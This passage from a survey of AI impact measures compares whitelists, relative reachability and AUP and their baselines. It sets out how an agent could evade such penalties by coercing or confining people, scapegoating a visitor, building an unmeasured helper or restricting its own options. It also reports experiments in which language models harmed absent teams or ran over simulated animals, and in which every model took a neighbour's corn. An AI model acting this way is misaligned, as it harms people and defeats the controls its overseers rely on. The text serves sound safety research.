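| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

Even when 21% of the accepted fixes had flaws, the system recovered less than half of the success it had lost by always playing safe. The trade-off was milder in a text adventure, where one setting cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without reducing the agent's reward. A penalty therefore reduces usefulness much more when the most rewarding actions are also the harmful ones. The method also relies on observing harm after it happens, and the paper describes it as poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

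### Favours between agents

*The Helpful Agent Problem* describes an experiment in which a penalty reduced harm while most of the useful help continued. Two AI agents work on separate tasks in a shared codebase, and each can edit only the files it owns. One agent, the requester, needs a change to a file that the other owns. A reviewer normally makes such changes but has stopped answering. The owner can make the change itself, although it earns nothing for doing so.

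Other teams also depend on these files but take no part in the conversation. In the trap tasks, the obvious change breaks an absent team's service, while a more careful change would help the requester just as much. For example, a requester needs ten-character product codes, but a shared function produces eight-character ones. The owner can change the length for everyone or add an optional setting that leaves everyone else's codes unchanged.

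The agents earned ten points for each test their own work passed. In the penalty condition, their instructions added that both agents would lose ten points for each test that an absent team's service failed. They also saw a running record of the points they had lost. All the agents used GPT-6 Luna, and each condition had 20 runs of ten trap tasks.

The penalty cut the share of favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, and the share of tasks with a favour from 77.5% to 70.5%. The same experiment also tested two kinds of feedback without a penalty.

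| Condition | Favours in 200 tasks | Harmful | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or feedback | 155 | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty | 141 | 34 | 107 |
| Feedback naming the failed tests and the files responsible | 165 | 42 | 123 |
| Feedback that also identified the exact edit | 174 | 36 | 138 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, and the number of safe ones rose by 20, because owners often switched to the careful change instead of refusing. The penalty also suppressed some harmless help. In one task, the owner safely extended how long a single service kept its logs when there was no penalty, but with the penalty it only endorsed the proposal and did not edit the file.

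Feedback reduced harm by about as much as the penalty did, and the agents did more favours than before. Agents in the penalty condition also received repeated information about the harm, so some of the penalty's benefit may have come from that information rather than from the lost points.

The experiment provides little evidence about unforeseen effects. The testers wrote the absent teams' tests in advance, so the penalty covered harms that somebody had thought of and could measure. Relative reachability and AUP are meant to work without such tests. Every trap also had a safe solution, which real conflicts between teams may lack. The experiment used only one size of penalty, so it can't show how quickly help would disappear under a heavier one. The agents read about the penalty in their instructions, and nobody trained them on it or made them compute the best plan under it.

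Telling agents not to make any change that their own task did not need had a much larger effect. On a mixture of trap tasks and harmless ones, this strict rule stopped favours completely, and the requester failed every task. The reviewer's absence explains much of this loss. In a smaller test where the reviewer always answered, the agents did no favours even without the rule, and the requester succeeded in 93% of tasks, compared with 54% when the reviewer answered only during the warm-up.

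## How each design treats changes made by other people

So far the robot in the five-change room has worked alone. In a real house, other people also break vases, mend lamps and open doors, and any penalty has to handle their changes somehow.

The basic effect whitelist penalizes the robot for any unlisted change it observes, whoever made it. Suppose a family breaks ten cups a year. With a penalty weight of 5, the robot loses four points for each broken cup, or 40 points a year. It might lose only three points for the time spent locking the cups in a cupboard, which carries no penalty because they remain cups. The robot therefore locks them away. It also has a reason to hide a spare bulb from anyone who wants to mend a broken lamp, since "broken lamp to working lamp" is not on its list.

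Turner, writing as TurnTrout, called a whitelisting agent clingy when it stops other people from having certain effects as well as avoiding them itself. A whitelist discourages the agent from taking people apart for raw materials, since nobody would list that change. But if the penalty is large compared with the task reward, the agent's easiest plan may be to put every relevant object into "protected stasis" and pursue the task around them. Turner thought this might not be a problem if the task reward was nearly right and the penalty well scaled.

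The strict ban proposed by Zhang and colleagues makes matters worse because it forbids any plan in which a locked feature changes, whoever changes it. If a child might knock over the vase while the robot is sweeping, the robot has to keep the child out or conclude that it has no permitted way to sweep.

Abram Demski considered clinginess the most damning of the faults TurnTrout had admitted. He argued that, ideally, adding a safeguard to an AI that already wants the right things should not make it want the wrong ones. If the robot's task reward already reflected everything the family cares about, the robot would let them use the cups and accept an occasional breakage. Adding the whitelist would give it a reason to lock the cups away.

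### Whose effect is it?

Penalizing the agent only for its own effects requires deciding which effects are its own, which is hard. TurnTrout describes several ways someone could cause a small forest fire in California. They might light it, persuade another person to light it, unintentionally provoke that person into lighting it, or set off a chain of tiny disturbances that ends in a fire. Someone who could foresee everything would find no real difference between these cases, since the forest burns if they act and doesn't burn if they do nothing. TurnTrout suspects that people regard some effects as beyond their control because they are uncertain what their actions will lead to.

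In the comments, Victoria Krakovna suggested an inaction baseline, which would penalize the agent for an unlisted change only if the change would not have happened by default. The robot would then incur no penalty for the family's ten cups. TurnTrout replied that people also react to what the agent does. If the robot cleans the living room so well that the family holds a party there and breaks twelve glasses, the robot is penalized for the glasses, because nobody would have held a party in the dirty room. The robot therefore has a reason to prevent the party, but people also want to be free to respond to what the agent does.

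It is also hard to say what the world would look like without an advanced AI's actions. Turner pointed out that if such an AI did nothing, its makers would probably conclude that the design had failed and try another, so the inaction baseline would include the unknown effects of a different AI.

### The iterative counterfactual

Turner's follow-up post proposes a fix in three stages, all assuming that the agent can identify everyone involved and predict their behavior perfectly. If the agent makes a single choice and then stops, comparing that choice with inaction is enough.

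In the second stage, the agent and a person both act repeatedly, but neither one's actions change what the other can do later. The agent now simulates a world where it does nothing but the person behaves as though they had watched it carry out its plan. If seeing the agent work prompts the person to smash a glass, they smash it in the simulation too, so the agent is not penalized for the broken glass.

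This fails when the agent's actions change what the person can do. In Turner's example, the agent pushes a vase to the left, within reach of a person, who decides to break it. In the simulation, the person behaves as if the vase had moved, but it is still out of reach and survives. The agent is therefore penalized for the real breakage, although the person chose to break the vase.

In the final version, the iterative counterfactual, the agent compares two futures at each step, one with its next action and one without it. Both include everything that has happened so far, and the agent receives a penalty for effects that occur only if it takes the action.

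| Comparison | With the agent's action | Without it | Charged to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan against doing nothing | vase moved and broken | vase untouched | the move and the breakage |
| Step 1: the agent pushes the vase | vase moved | vase untouched | the move |
| Step 2: the person breaks the vase | vase broken | vase broken | nothing |

A category-based whitelist does not penalize the move, so the agent's total penalty is zero. This works only if the comparison at step 1 excludes the person's response to the push. Otherwise, the breakage would appear in that comparison as an effect of the push.

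Turner adds that the agent is penalized only for effects that also occur, at the same moment, when it carries out the whole plan. Without this condition, an agent that pushed a vase off a table and caught it would be penalized for a breakage that never happened, because a simulation that stops after the push ends with the vase in pieces. Exact matching also means that if an asteroid is about to destroy a town, the agent is still penalized for smashing the town's vases, since it would smash them earlier and in a different way than the asteroid would.

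The number of simulations grows with the number of steps and does not depend on how many people are present. Each simulation still needs a perfect prediction of what those people will do.

### Getting someone else to break the vase

With the iterative counterfactual, the robot no longer has a reason to prevent the party. But it can still use a visitor as a scapegoat. If a vase blocks its path, the robot can threaten the visitor until they break the vase, and the breakage then counts as the visitor's choice. Turner mentions threats and more direct coercion, and a bribe or a lie would work as well.

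Turner concluded that impact measures lie on a scale. At one end, the agent is held responsible for all the consequences of its actions, including what people do in response, so it gains by taking away their freedom to act. At the other end, it is not held responsible for anything people do, which is safe only if it cannot corrupt them. Turner thought the iterative version would keep a well-aligned agent well aligned, as Demski had asked, but would leave a badly aligned agent about as dangerous as before, because it could cause harm through other people.

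A rule somewhere in the middle would have to distinguish between a person who breaks a vase because the robot is holding a gun to their head and a person who sees the robot do something and then decides to break the vase. In both cases the vase would have survived if the robot had done nothing. Turner saw no way to separate the two cases without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable, and impact measures were supposed to avoid such judgements. In the earlier discussion of whitelisting, Turner had given little weight to the possibility that responsibility depends on ethics in this way.

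Turner still thought a better formula might exist, perhaps one based on the Shapley value. This rule from game theory divides a joint result among the participants according to what each adds, averaged over every order in which they could join. It doesn't obviously help here, because the robot and the person are both necessary for the breakage. Each would be assigned half of the 0.8 penalty, whether the robot used a gun or merely moved the vase.

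Krakovna doubted that penalizing the agent for people's reactions would necessarily lead it to immobilize them, since immobilizing people is itself a large effect. The penalty might instead encourage the agent to avoid undue influence. Turner did not know how to count "stopping people from having effects" as an effect without creating a strong incentive for offsetting.

With a whitelist, a designer could at least add categories for free and confined people, so that locking someone up would be an unlisted change. This would protect the family but not their access to the cups, because locking a cup in a cupboard doesn't change the cup's category. It also wouldn't detect a robot distracting people or hiding things from them.

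### The patient who recovers

TurnTrout listed offsetting among the faults that whitelisting avoids. For example, an agent might cure cancer but kill an equal number of people to keep its overall impact low. Krakovna was not convinced, doubting that a list could cover all the consequences of a cure. Demski described a similar case, in which an agent penalized for long-term effects might cure a patient of a fatal disease and then kill the patient to prevent the many unlisted changes that the patient would otherwise go on to cause.

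TurnTrout was right about offsetting in the narrower sense. The robot at the conveyor belt puts the rescued vase back because its penalty shrinks when the world returns to the baseline. A whitelist penalty never shrinks in this way. A robot that rescues a vase and later breaks it still gets a penalty of 0.8 for the breakage. If the whitelist has a quota for breakages that would have happened anyway, breaking the rescued vase may add no penalty, but the robot gains nothing by doing it.

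The patient's case differs because most of the penalty comes from changes the patient makes later. Suppose the agent's task is to cure people and "sick person to healthy person" is on the list. A cured patient will break 50 things in the rest of their life, and the agent is penalized for each because the patient would otherwise have died. These penalties add up to 40 before the designer applies the penalty weight. Killing the patient is also an unlisted change, but its penalty is only 0.8. Keeping the patient sedated in a locked ward could incur no penalty if the agent has no separate category for sedated people.

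TurnTrout expected a clingy agent to cure people of cancer and then put them in stasis. On this view, clinginess causes the problem, which disappears once the agent is no longer penalized for what other people do. The iterative counterfactual would therefore avoid this outcome, but only by allowing scapegoating.

### Relative reachability and AUP

With the starting state as baseline, relative reachability and AUP are clingy too, which is why the robot in the sushi test took away the customer's meal. The stepwise inaction baseline removes this incentive because, once the robot has acted, the next baseline includes other people's responses and the robot gains nothing by stopping them. The tests provide evidence only for the simplest case. The customer eats any sushi that reaches the end of the belt, and the people in the other grid worlds also follow fixed routines. No test includes a person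 who reacts to the robot or whom the robot could use as a scapegoat.

Whether the robot accounts for people's reactions before it acts depends on how many steps ahead its penalty covers. Suppose a visitor is waiting outside the closed door of the five-change room. If the robot opens the door, the visitor walks in and breaks the vase two steps later. A penalty that compares only the next states doesn't count the breakage, and by the time the vase breaks, the baseline includes it. The robot can therefore use the visitor to break the vase without being penalized for the breakage, as it could with the iterative counterfactual.

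Krakovna and colleagues compare simulated futures to detect delayed damage, and these futures can include people's reactions. With the same numbers as for the vase on the belt, relative reachability gives the robot a penalty of about 0.41 for opening the door. AUP with its four auxiliary goals gives the robot a penalty of 0.25 for the loss of the vase, if AUP compares the futures after the breakage. Threatening the visitor would not lower either penalty, because neither depends on who breaks the vase.

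However, the robot can avoid this penalty by first locking the visitor in another room. The vase is safe while the door is closed, and the robot can let the visitor out later, so undiscounted relative reachability does not penalize the confinement. The robot can then open the door without penalty. A robot that is about to paint a car pink also gains by first getting the owner out of the way. Turner acknowledged that an early version of AUP had this weakness, since an agent could reduce its penalty by concealing its plans or otherwise limiting people's reactions.

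Relative reachability and AUP therefore avoid only part of the trade-off. The stepwise baseline stops the robot from interfering after it has acted, but the designer still has to decide whether people's reactions count as impact.

| How the robot is charged | Vase would have broken anyway | Visitor breaks it because the robot opened the door | What the robot gains by doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitelist, every change | 0.8 | 0.8 | locking up vases or people |
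| Whitelist, inaction baseline | 0 | 0.8 | preventing reactions, before or after it acts |
| Whitelist, iterative counterfactual | 0 | 0 | using people to break things |
| Relative reachability or AUP, stepwise baseline, next state only | 0 | 0 | using people to break things |
| Relative reachability, stepwise baseline, simulated futures | 0 | 0.41 | preventing reactions before it acts |
| AUP, stepwise baseline, simulated futures | 0 | 0.25 | preventing reactions before it acts |

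Turner proposed adding to AUP a penalty large enough to rule out any action that does not make the agent's own goal more attainable than doing nothing would. Locking up the visitor does not help the robot open the door, so this check would prevent it. But if the visitor might also get in the robot's way, locking them up would help with the task, and the check would allow it.

The simulated futures can also exaggerate people's reactions, because the robot does nothing in them after its first action. A robot that intends to open the door and then warn the visitor about the vase receives the same penalty as if it would give no warning, so it has more reason to keep the visitor away. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating what the agent would actually do next, for example by using its current policy.

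People are also hard to predict. A robot that delays someone in a corridor for a second may change the rest of their day, so two simulated futures can differ greatly for no important reason. Lindner and colleagues argue that, in settings this sensitive, a penalty strong enough to matter stops the agent from acting at all, while a weaker one allows real damage. They favour Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of single futures. If the visitor breaks the vase on one day in ten whatever the robot does, the probability stays at 10% and the robot receives no penalty. If the robot smashes the vase itself, the probability rises to 100% and the robot is penalised. In 2021 Lindner and colleagues knew of nobody who had turned this idea into a working penalty. It would reduce the penalty for chance events, but a threat and an innocent remark that raised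 the probability equally would still be penalised equally.

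## Whether any of these designs holds for far more capable agents

A limit that works on a small grid might fail once a far more capable agent looks for ways around it. Abram Demski raised this objection in the comments on TurnTrout's whitelisting post. An agent that maximises its reward minus a penalty searches for plans with a small penalty. A weak agent finds only the plans its designers had in mind, such as walking round the vase, but a much stronger one also finds plans whose penalty is small for reasons nobody intended. Demski expected this of every impact measure proposed so far, because each creates new problems when an agent optimises hard against it. On this view, researchers have to get the idea of low impact exactly right for it to work in a very intelligent system.

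Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, calls the missing property robustness to scale. A design has this property if it keeps working, or at least fails gracefully, as the AI becomes more capable. Clinginess gets worse with scale. A clingy household robot locks up the cups, but Demski suggested that a vastly more capable agent might try to take over every part of the universe it could reach to prevent changes there.

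Demski also worried that methods for stopping cleaning robots from breaking vases could lull researchers into thinking they had been careful enough with far more intelligent systems. Funders might not be able to tell the two kinds of work apart.

TurnTrout had already doubted that whitelisting would be robust to scale, and accepted that even an ideal version could not align an otherwise unaligned agent. But TurnTrout argued that an off switch has the same limitation, and that giving up such safeguards would be like removing a car's seat belt to save weight. TurnTrout also defended publishing imperfect designs, because others waste time repeating failed attempts they haven't heard about, and because readers learn how hard the problem is when they see a plausible design fail. Demski agreed that exploratory work was valuable, and objected mainly to TurnTrout's confidence that whitelisting would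 contribute to safety in the short and medium term.

The seat-belt comparison works only for safeguards that cause no harm themselves. A clingy whitelist doesn't meet that condition, because it gives even a well-meaning agent a reason to restrain people.

### When a floor becomes a set of tiles

A whitelist can fail even if the agent doesn't try to get around it. TurnTrout gives the example of an agent whose whitelist discourages it from breaking up a tiled floor. Suppose the agent learns more about buildings and begins to represent the floor as 200 separate tiles. If it levers them up and stacks them in a corner, each one is still classified as a tile. With the same whitelist, the penalty falls from 0.8 under the old categories to zero under the new ones.

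In what alignment researchers call an ontological crisis, an agent revises the categories used to define its goal, and it becomes unclear how the goal applies. More capable agents are likely to face such crises more often, because better categories help them predict the world. An agent that can choose its own categories could also gain by choosing ones under which its plans incur no penalties.

TurnTrout at first hoped for a simple rule under which a goal gives the same score to the same world before and after the revision. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, had already developed a similar idea called "rescuing the utility function". Under TurnTrout's rule, the agent would still incur a penalty of 0.8 for stacking the tiles. But a program can apply the rule only if it can match 200 tiles lying side by side to the whitelist's "floor" category. TurnTrout thought it would be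 hard to prove that a whitelist survives such revisions, even with the correct translation between old and new categories.

A designer could instead freeze the original object detector and use it only to compute the penalty, while the agent's own understanding improves. The stacked tiles would still count as a broken floor. However, a highly capable agent might understand the detector better than its designers do, and it could replace the tiles with a printed sheet that the detector classifies as a floor with probability 0.9. Freezing the detector avoids the ontological crisis but leaves the whitelist open to Demski's objection.

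New categories also make permissions ambiguous. If an agent with 50 categories splits each one in two, the number of possible directed changes rises from 2,450 to 9,900. An old entry such as "closed door to open door" may now cover ordinary doors and fire doors. If the agent applies the entry to both, it may prop open a fire door that the people who made the list would have kept shut. If it applies the entry to neither, it cannot open any door without a penalty.

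Impact penalties have the same problem. Relative reachability depends on which states the agent distinguishes, and an auxiliary reward for a whole floor needs translating just as a whitelist entry does.

### A helper outside the measurement

Relative reachability and AUP have a different weakness, which is that they measure the agent's own abilities. Stuart Armstrong (2020) argues in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that an agent could build a helper, or subagent, to carry out its task while its own measured abilities stay the same. The subagent could then have a large effect on the world that the penalty doesn't reflect.

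Suppose an AUP agent's only auxiliary goal is to reach a certain button, and it starts eight steps away. With a discount factor of 0.9, the goal is worth 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. If the agent walks to within one step of the button, the goal is worth 0.9, so the penalty with the inaction baseline is 0.47. If a helper goes there instead and the agent cannot give it orders, the agent is still eight steps away and its penalty is zero. If the agent could order the helper to press the button, the goal would become easier to achieve and the penalty would rise. The agent therefore benefits from giving up some control over the helper.

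Armstrong concludes that an agent can evade any penalty based on its own future options by restricting those options, without needing a helper. For example, an agent that makes itself unable to turn can walk straight past a button it would otherwise have to avoid, because it has no way of reaching the button. The penalty then only stops the agent from doing something, when it was supposed to stop the agent from becoming able to do it.

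The choice of baseline affects how much protection remains. With the stepwise inaction baseline, an agent incurs no penalty when it does nothing, so it can stay idle once the helper is running, and only building the helper could incur a penalty. With the plain inaction baseline, the agent can still be penalised after the helper is built. A penalty on lost abilities then still works, because the agent itself must remain able to reach what it could reach before. A penalty on gained abilities mostly fails. Armstrong therefore considers the argument more damaging to AUP, which is meant to limit an agent's power, than to relative reachability, which is meant to preserve options. But relative reachability did best in the grid-world tests with the stepwise baseline, which a helper defeats.

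The basic whitelist is less exposed because it penalizes observed breakage no matter who causes it. But if a designer fixes its clinginess by exempting changes that others make, the exemption may also cover changes that a helper makes.

Counting the helper's abilities as the agent's own would require a definition of a helper. Armstrong points out that the agent could set a boulder rolling to do the same job, and it makes no sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it chose another direction. A commenter on the post raised a similar problem, that the formula doesn't distinguish helpers from people, and expected that robust measures would need to include details of the particular environment. Someone replied that simple measures had already worked in complex environments. The SafeLife experiments support that claim about complex environments, but they did not test an agent capable of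 planning its way around the measure.

Turner proposed a repair in 2020 that dropped the separate auxiliary goals and penalized the agent for becoming better able to pursue its own task. A powerful helper would make the task easier to achieve, so building one should incur the penalty. Armstrong replied that the agent might still avoid the penalty by timing the construction so that, at each step, continuing and pausing led to the same expected reward. Turner largely agreed that the underlying problem was an agent's ability to restrict its own future actions. The repair also removes protection against ordinary side effects, since breaking a vase doesn't make a robot better at delivering boxes.

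It is uncertain how easily a real agent could do any of this. Armstrong's examples are small constructed worlds, and a large set of auxiliary goals would impose many constraints on a helper at once. But Armstrong expects a powerful agent to find a way to satisfy these constraints, and notes that the helper only has to incur a smaller penalty than the agent would by acting itself.

### When better foresight stops the agent

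Greater capability can also make an agent useless. Lindner and colleagues argue that the better an agent predicts consequences, the more impact it finds in each action. A robot that can foresee only the next minute treats moving across a room as trivial. A robot with a powerful physics engine may predict that the same movement will eventually change the weather. A penalty weight low enough to let this robot move may be too low to stop it from causing a hurricane.

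This matters most for actions that many tasks require, such as moving. A penalty that stops a robot from firing a weapon would rarely interfere with its work. Lindner and colleagues don't recommend limiting the agent's foresight, because it needs foresight to avoid side effects. Describing the world more coarsely helps only partly, because even coarse features such as the weather respond to small disturbances, and an advanced agent may replace the designer's features with its own.

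Some researchers conclude that a penalty has to distinguish good effects from bad ones. Their example is an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose two reactions each earn ten points a day, one releasing a tonne of toxic waste and the other five tonnes of harmless oxygen. The AI chooses the toxic reaction at any penalty weight between 0 and 10 points per tonne and shuts the plant down above 10, so no positive weight makes it choose the harmless reaction. The penalty would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

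The mass of waste is a cruder measure than AUP. An auxiliary reward for a healthy river would distinguish the two reactions, but Lindner and colleagues point out that the designer must then specify what matters and could get that wrong as easily as the original reward.

They also question the usual advice to start with a high penalty weight and lower it until the agent becomes useful, because the range of weights that make the agent both useful and safe can be very narrow. Suppose it runs from 8 to 9, and the designer starts at 100 and halves the weight each time. The agent does nothing at 12.5 and does harm at the next step, 6.25. With a highly capable agent, the designer might not get another attempt.

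Turner argued in 2020 that gradually lowering the penalty weight is safe if every catastrophic plan has a penalty at least, say, ten times that of the most disruptive plan the designers want. If the two plans earn similar rewards, the weights that allow the wanted plan but rule out the catastrophic one span a factor of ten, so repeatedly halving the weight cannot skip them. But this assumes that the agent cannot find a catastrophic plan with a small penalty, which is the point in dispute.

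Lindner and colleagues also suggest that, instead of subtracting the penalty, the agent could treat a high penalty as a reason to ask a person for guidance, especially when the plan also has a high reward. The designer would then not have to settle every trade-off in advance, but the agent would not ask about a plan whose impact the measure missed.

### Reasons for pessimism

In 2019 Turner asked other researchers why they were pessimistic about impact measures, and mostly held back from arguing. Oliver Habryka had recently recommended a grant for Turner's research but doubted that impact measures would lead to much progress on the central problems of alignment.

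Daniel Filan shared riceissa's doubt that an impact measure would add anything to an AI that understood human values. Running a computer gives off heat that changes the weather, which changes when people meet and which children they have. To treat this as low-impact, the agent would need to describe the world much as people do, and Filan suspected that teaching it to do so would take as much human input as teaching it human values.

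Victoria Krakovna had similar concerns but was less strict, holding that a measure can contain information about human values and still be worthwhile if it is easier to build than a complete account of those values. Krakovna pointed to a method that infers what people care about from how they have left their surroundings. An intact vase in a busy room, for example, suggests that people have taken care not to break it.

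Krakovna saw no easy way to handle remote, unpredictable effects. An agent penalized for all of them can do almost nothing, but a very capable agent penalized for none might deliberately use them to cause harm. Restricting the agent's ability to predict would help but would also make the agent less useful.

Turner thought these objections relied too heavily on defining impact as a change in the state of the world. An auxiliary reward for staying switched on, for instance, does not depend directly on the positions of air molecules. Filan still expected AUP either to rule out all realistic action or to miss harmful effects, unless its auxiliary goals reflected what people care about. A goal of staying switched on might discourage an agent from resisting shutdown, but would do little to keep it from breaking a vase.

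A commenter called Vaniver noted that even a perfect measure of impact fails if the task reward greatly overvalues something, because the agent will accept a large, correctly measured penalty for an even larger imaginary gain. Another participant, Demski, objected that an agent with an impact penalty still optimises hard for a formula that may be slightly wrong, and preferred agents that optimise less.

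One such agent is a quantilizer. It might choose at random from the best tenth of the plans a person could plausibly have made, instead of choosing the plan with the highest score. If a person would choose a disastrous plan one time in a thousand, this agent chooses it at most one time in a hundred. Demski accepted that a mild optimiser might cause a catastrophe through negligence, while a low-impact agent would try hard to avoid one. Demski still thought negligence was the easier problem to solve.

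Others asked whether a safe low-impact agent would be useful. A commenter called Ofer quoted Rohin Shah's view that a measure can hardly be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent do useful work. Turner quoted Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected people to need AI for large tasks such as negotiating agreements and improving institutions. Christiano also thought humans were more likely to lose control of the world gradually than through one action with an unexpectedly large impact. Turner also worried about competition, because if every developer needs an impact penalty to stay safe, the first one to set it too low or remove it could cause a disaster for everyone.

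The participants did not agree on an answer. In 2020, Turner gave a 65% chance that some version of AUP would solve side effects for a very wide range of real tasks, but only for agents less capable than people. Turner gave a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists.

### Learning what the user values

In the comments on TurnTrout's 2018 post, Wei Dai proposed that advanced agents might not need a separate limit on side effects. People will ask such agents to do things that unavoidably have many side effects, such as making money or winning a war. An agent making money should please its customers and may exploit some quirks of the stock market, but it must not rob a bank or manipulate elections. An agent fighting a war has to protect civilians, but not so absolutely that an enemy using human shields becomes unbeatable. To make such choices, an agent needs a detailed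 model of the user's values. The same model would also let it avoid breaking vases on simple tasks, so a separate limit would add nothing.

TurnTrout replied that this argument assumes a fully aligned agent. Designers may not know whether they have built one, so they may want an off switch and an impact measure as well. An agent that optimises a slightly wrong goal also tends towards extreme plans, which usually have large side effects. A conservative limit would reduce the damage if the agent's model of human values were wrong. Wei Dai summed this up as a "second line of defense", but pointed out that much of the literature presented low impact as the main way to get safe work out of an advanced AI.

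As a middle course, another commenter suggested having the agent list the effects of its plan in terms people understand, score them cautiously, and check that the plan had no other important consequences. Wei Dai doubted that the scoring could work without a full account of human values, since it would have to allow selling useful gadgets but forbid selling ones that might catch fire. The commenter thought that a cautious score did not need to rank every outcome, but conceded that winning a war would be very hard to specify.

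Wei Dai is right that an impact penalty cannot replace knowledge of values on a task like making money, because any penalty loose enough to permit a profitable new company will also permit many harmful ones. Turner's reply is stronger for limited tasks, where designers can set a tight limit without losing much. A second line of defence is most useful if it fails in different circumstances from the first, and the two may fail together if both depend on the same mistaken description of the world.

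*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* layers its safeguards, so if an agent found a way around the AUP term, the three safety terms ranked above it would still apply.

### Tractors and animals

An agent can know what people value and still not act on it. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine language models, each driving two simulated tractors to harvest corn. When an animal blocked the way, the tractor stopped and the model chose between driving over it, which used no extra fuel, and going around it, which usually used two units. The tractors had enough fuel to go around every animal.

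Under one set of instructions, the crew's score depended on crops, teamwork and "morality", which the instructions did not define. The other set left out morality. Neither set told the models to protect animals. The table gives the share of encounters in which each model drove over the animal, for the eight models with usable results under both sets.

| Model | Morality in the instructions | No mention of morality |
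|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The models understood the controls, since all of them avoided nearly every rock, which would have damaged the tractor. Most also seemed to know that killing an animal might be wrong. Without the moral instruction, DeepSeek considered in its reasoning whether it should avoid animals, but decided against it because the instructions mentioned no penalty. Greater skill at the task did not protect the animals. Terra harvested the most corn and spared nearly every animal under the moral instruction, but without that instruction it drove over every animal it met.

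The instruction to be moral was also fragile. The full instructions included four points about driving the tractor, none of which mentioned animals. Claude Sonnet 5 drove over animals in 17.8% of encounters with these points and about 3% without them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 38.7% and about 4%. Harmless text of the same length had no such effect on Gemini, so the length of the instructions does not explain the difference.

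This is evidence against relying on learned values alone, at least in models available by July 2026. It is less clear how the same models would treat real animals, because the setting was a game and the models were told that driving over things other than rocks carried no penalty. The experiment also did not test an impact penalty. When Brazilek and colleagues told two models that the score included their treatment of animals, both drove over fewer than 1% of the animals. Naming the harm therefore worked very well, but designers cannot name a harm they have not foreseen.

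The models could also take corn from a neighbour's field, and all of them did. The moral instruction didn't significantly change this. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the instruction affected how the models treated animals because the tractor stopped and presented each encounter as a choice, whereas nothing interrupted the theft.
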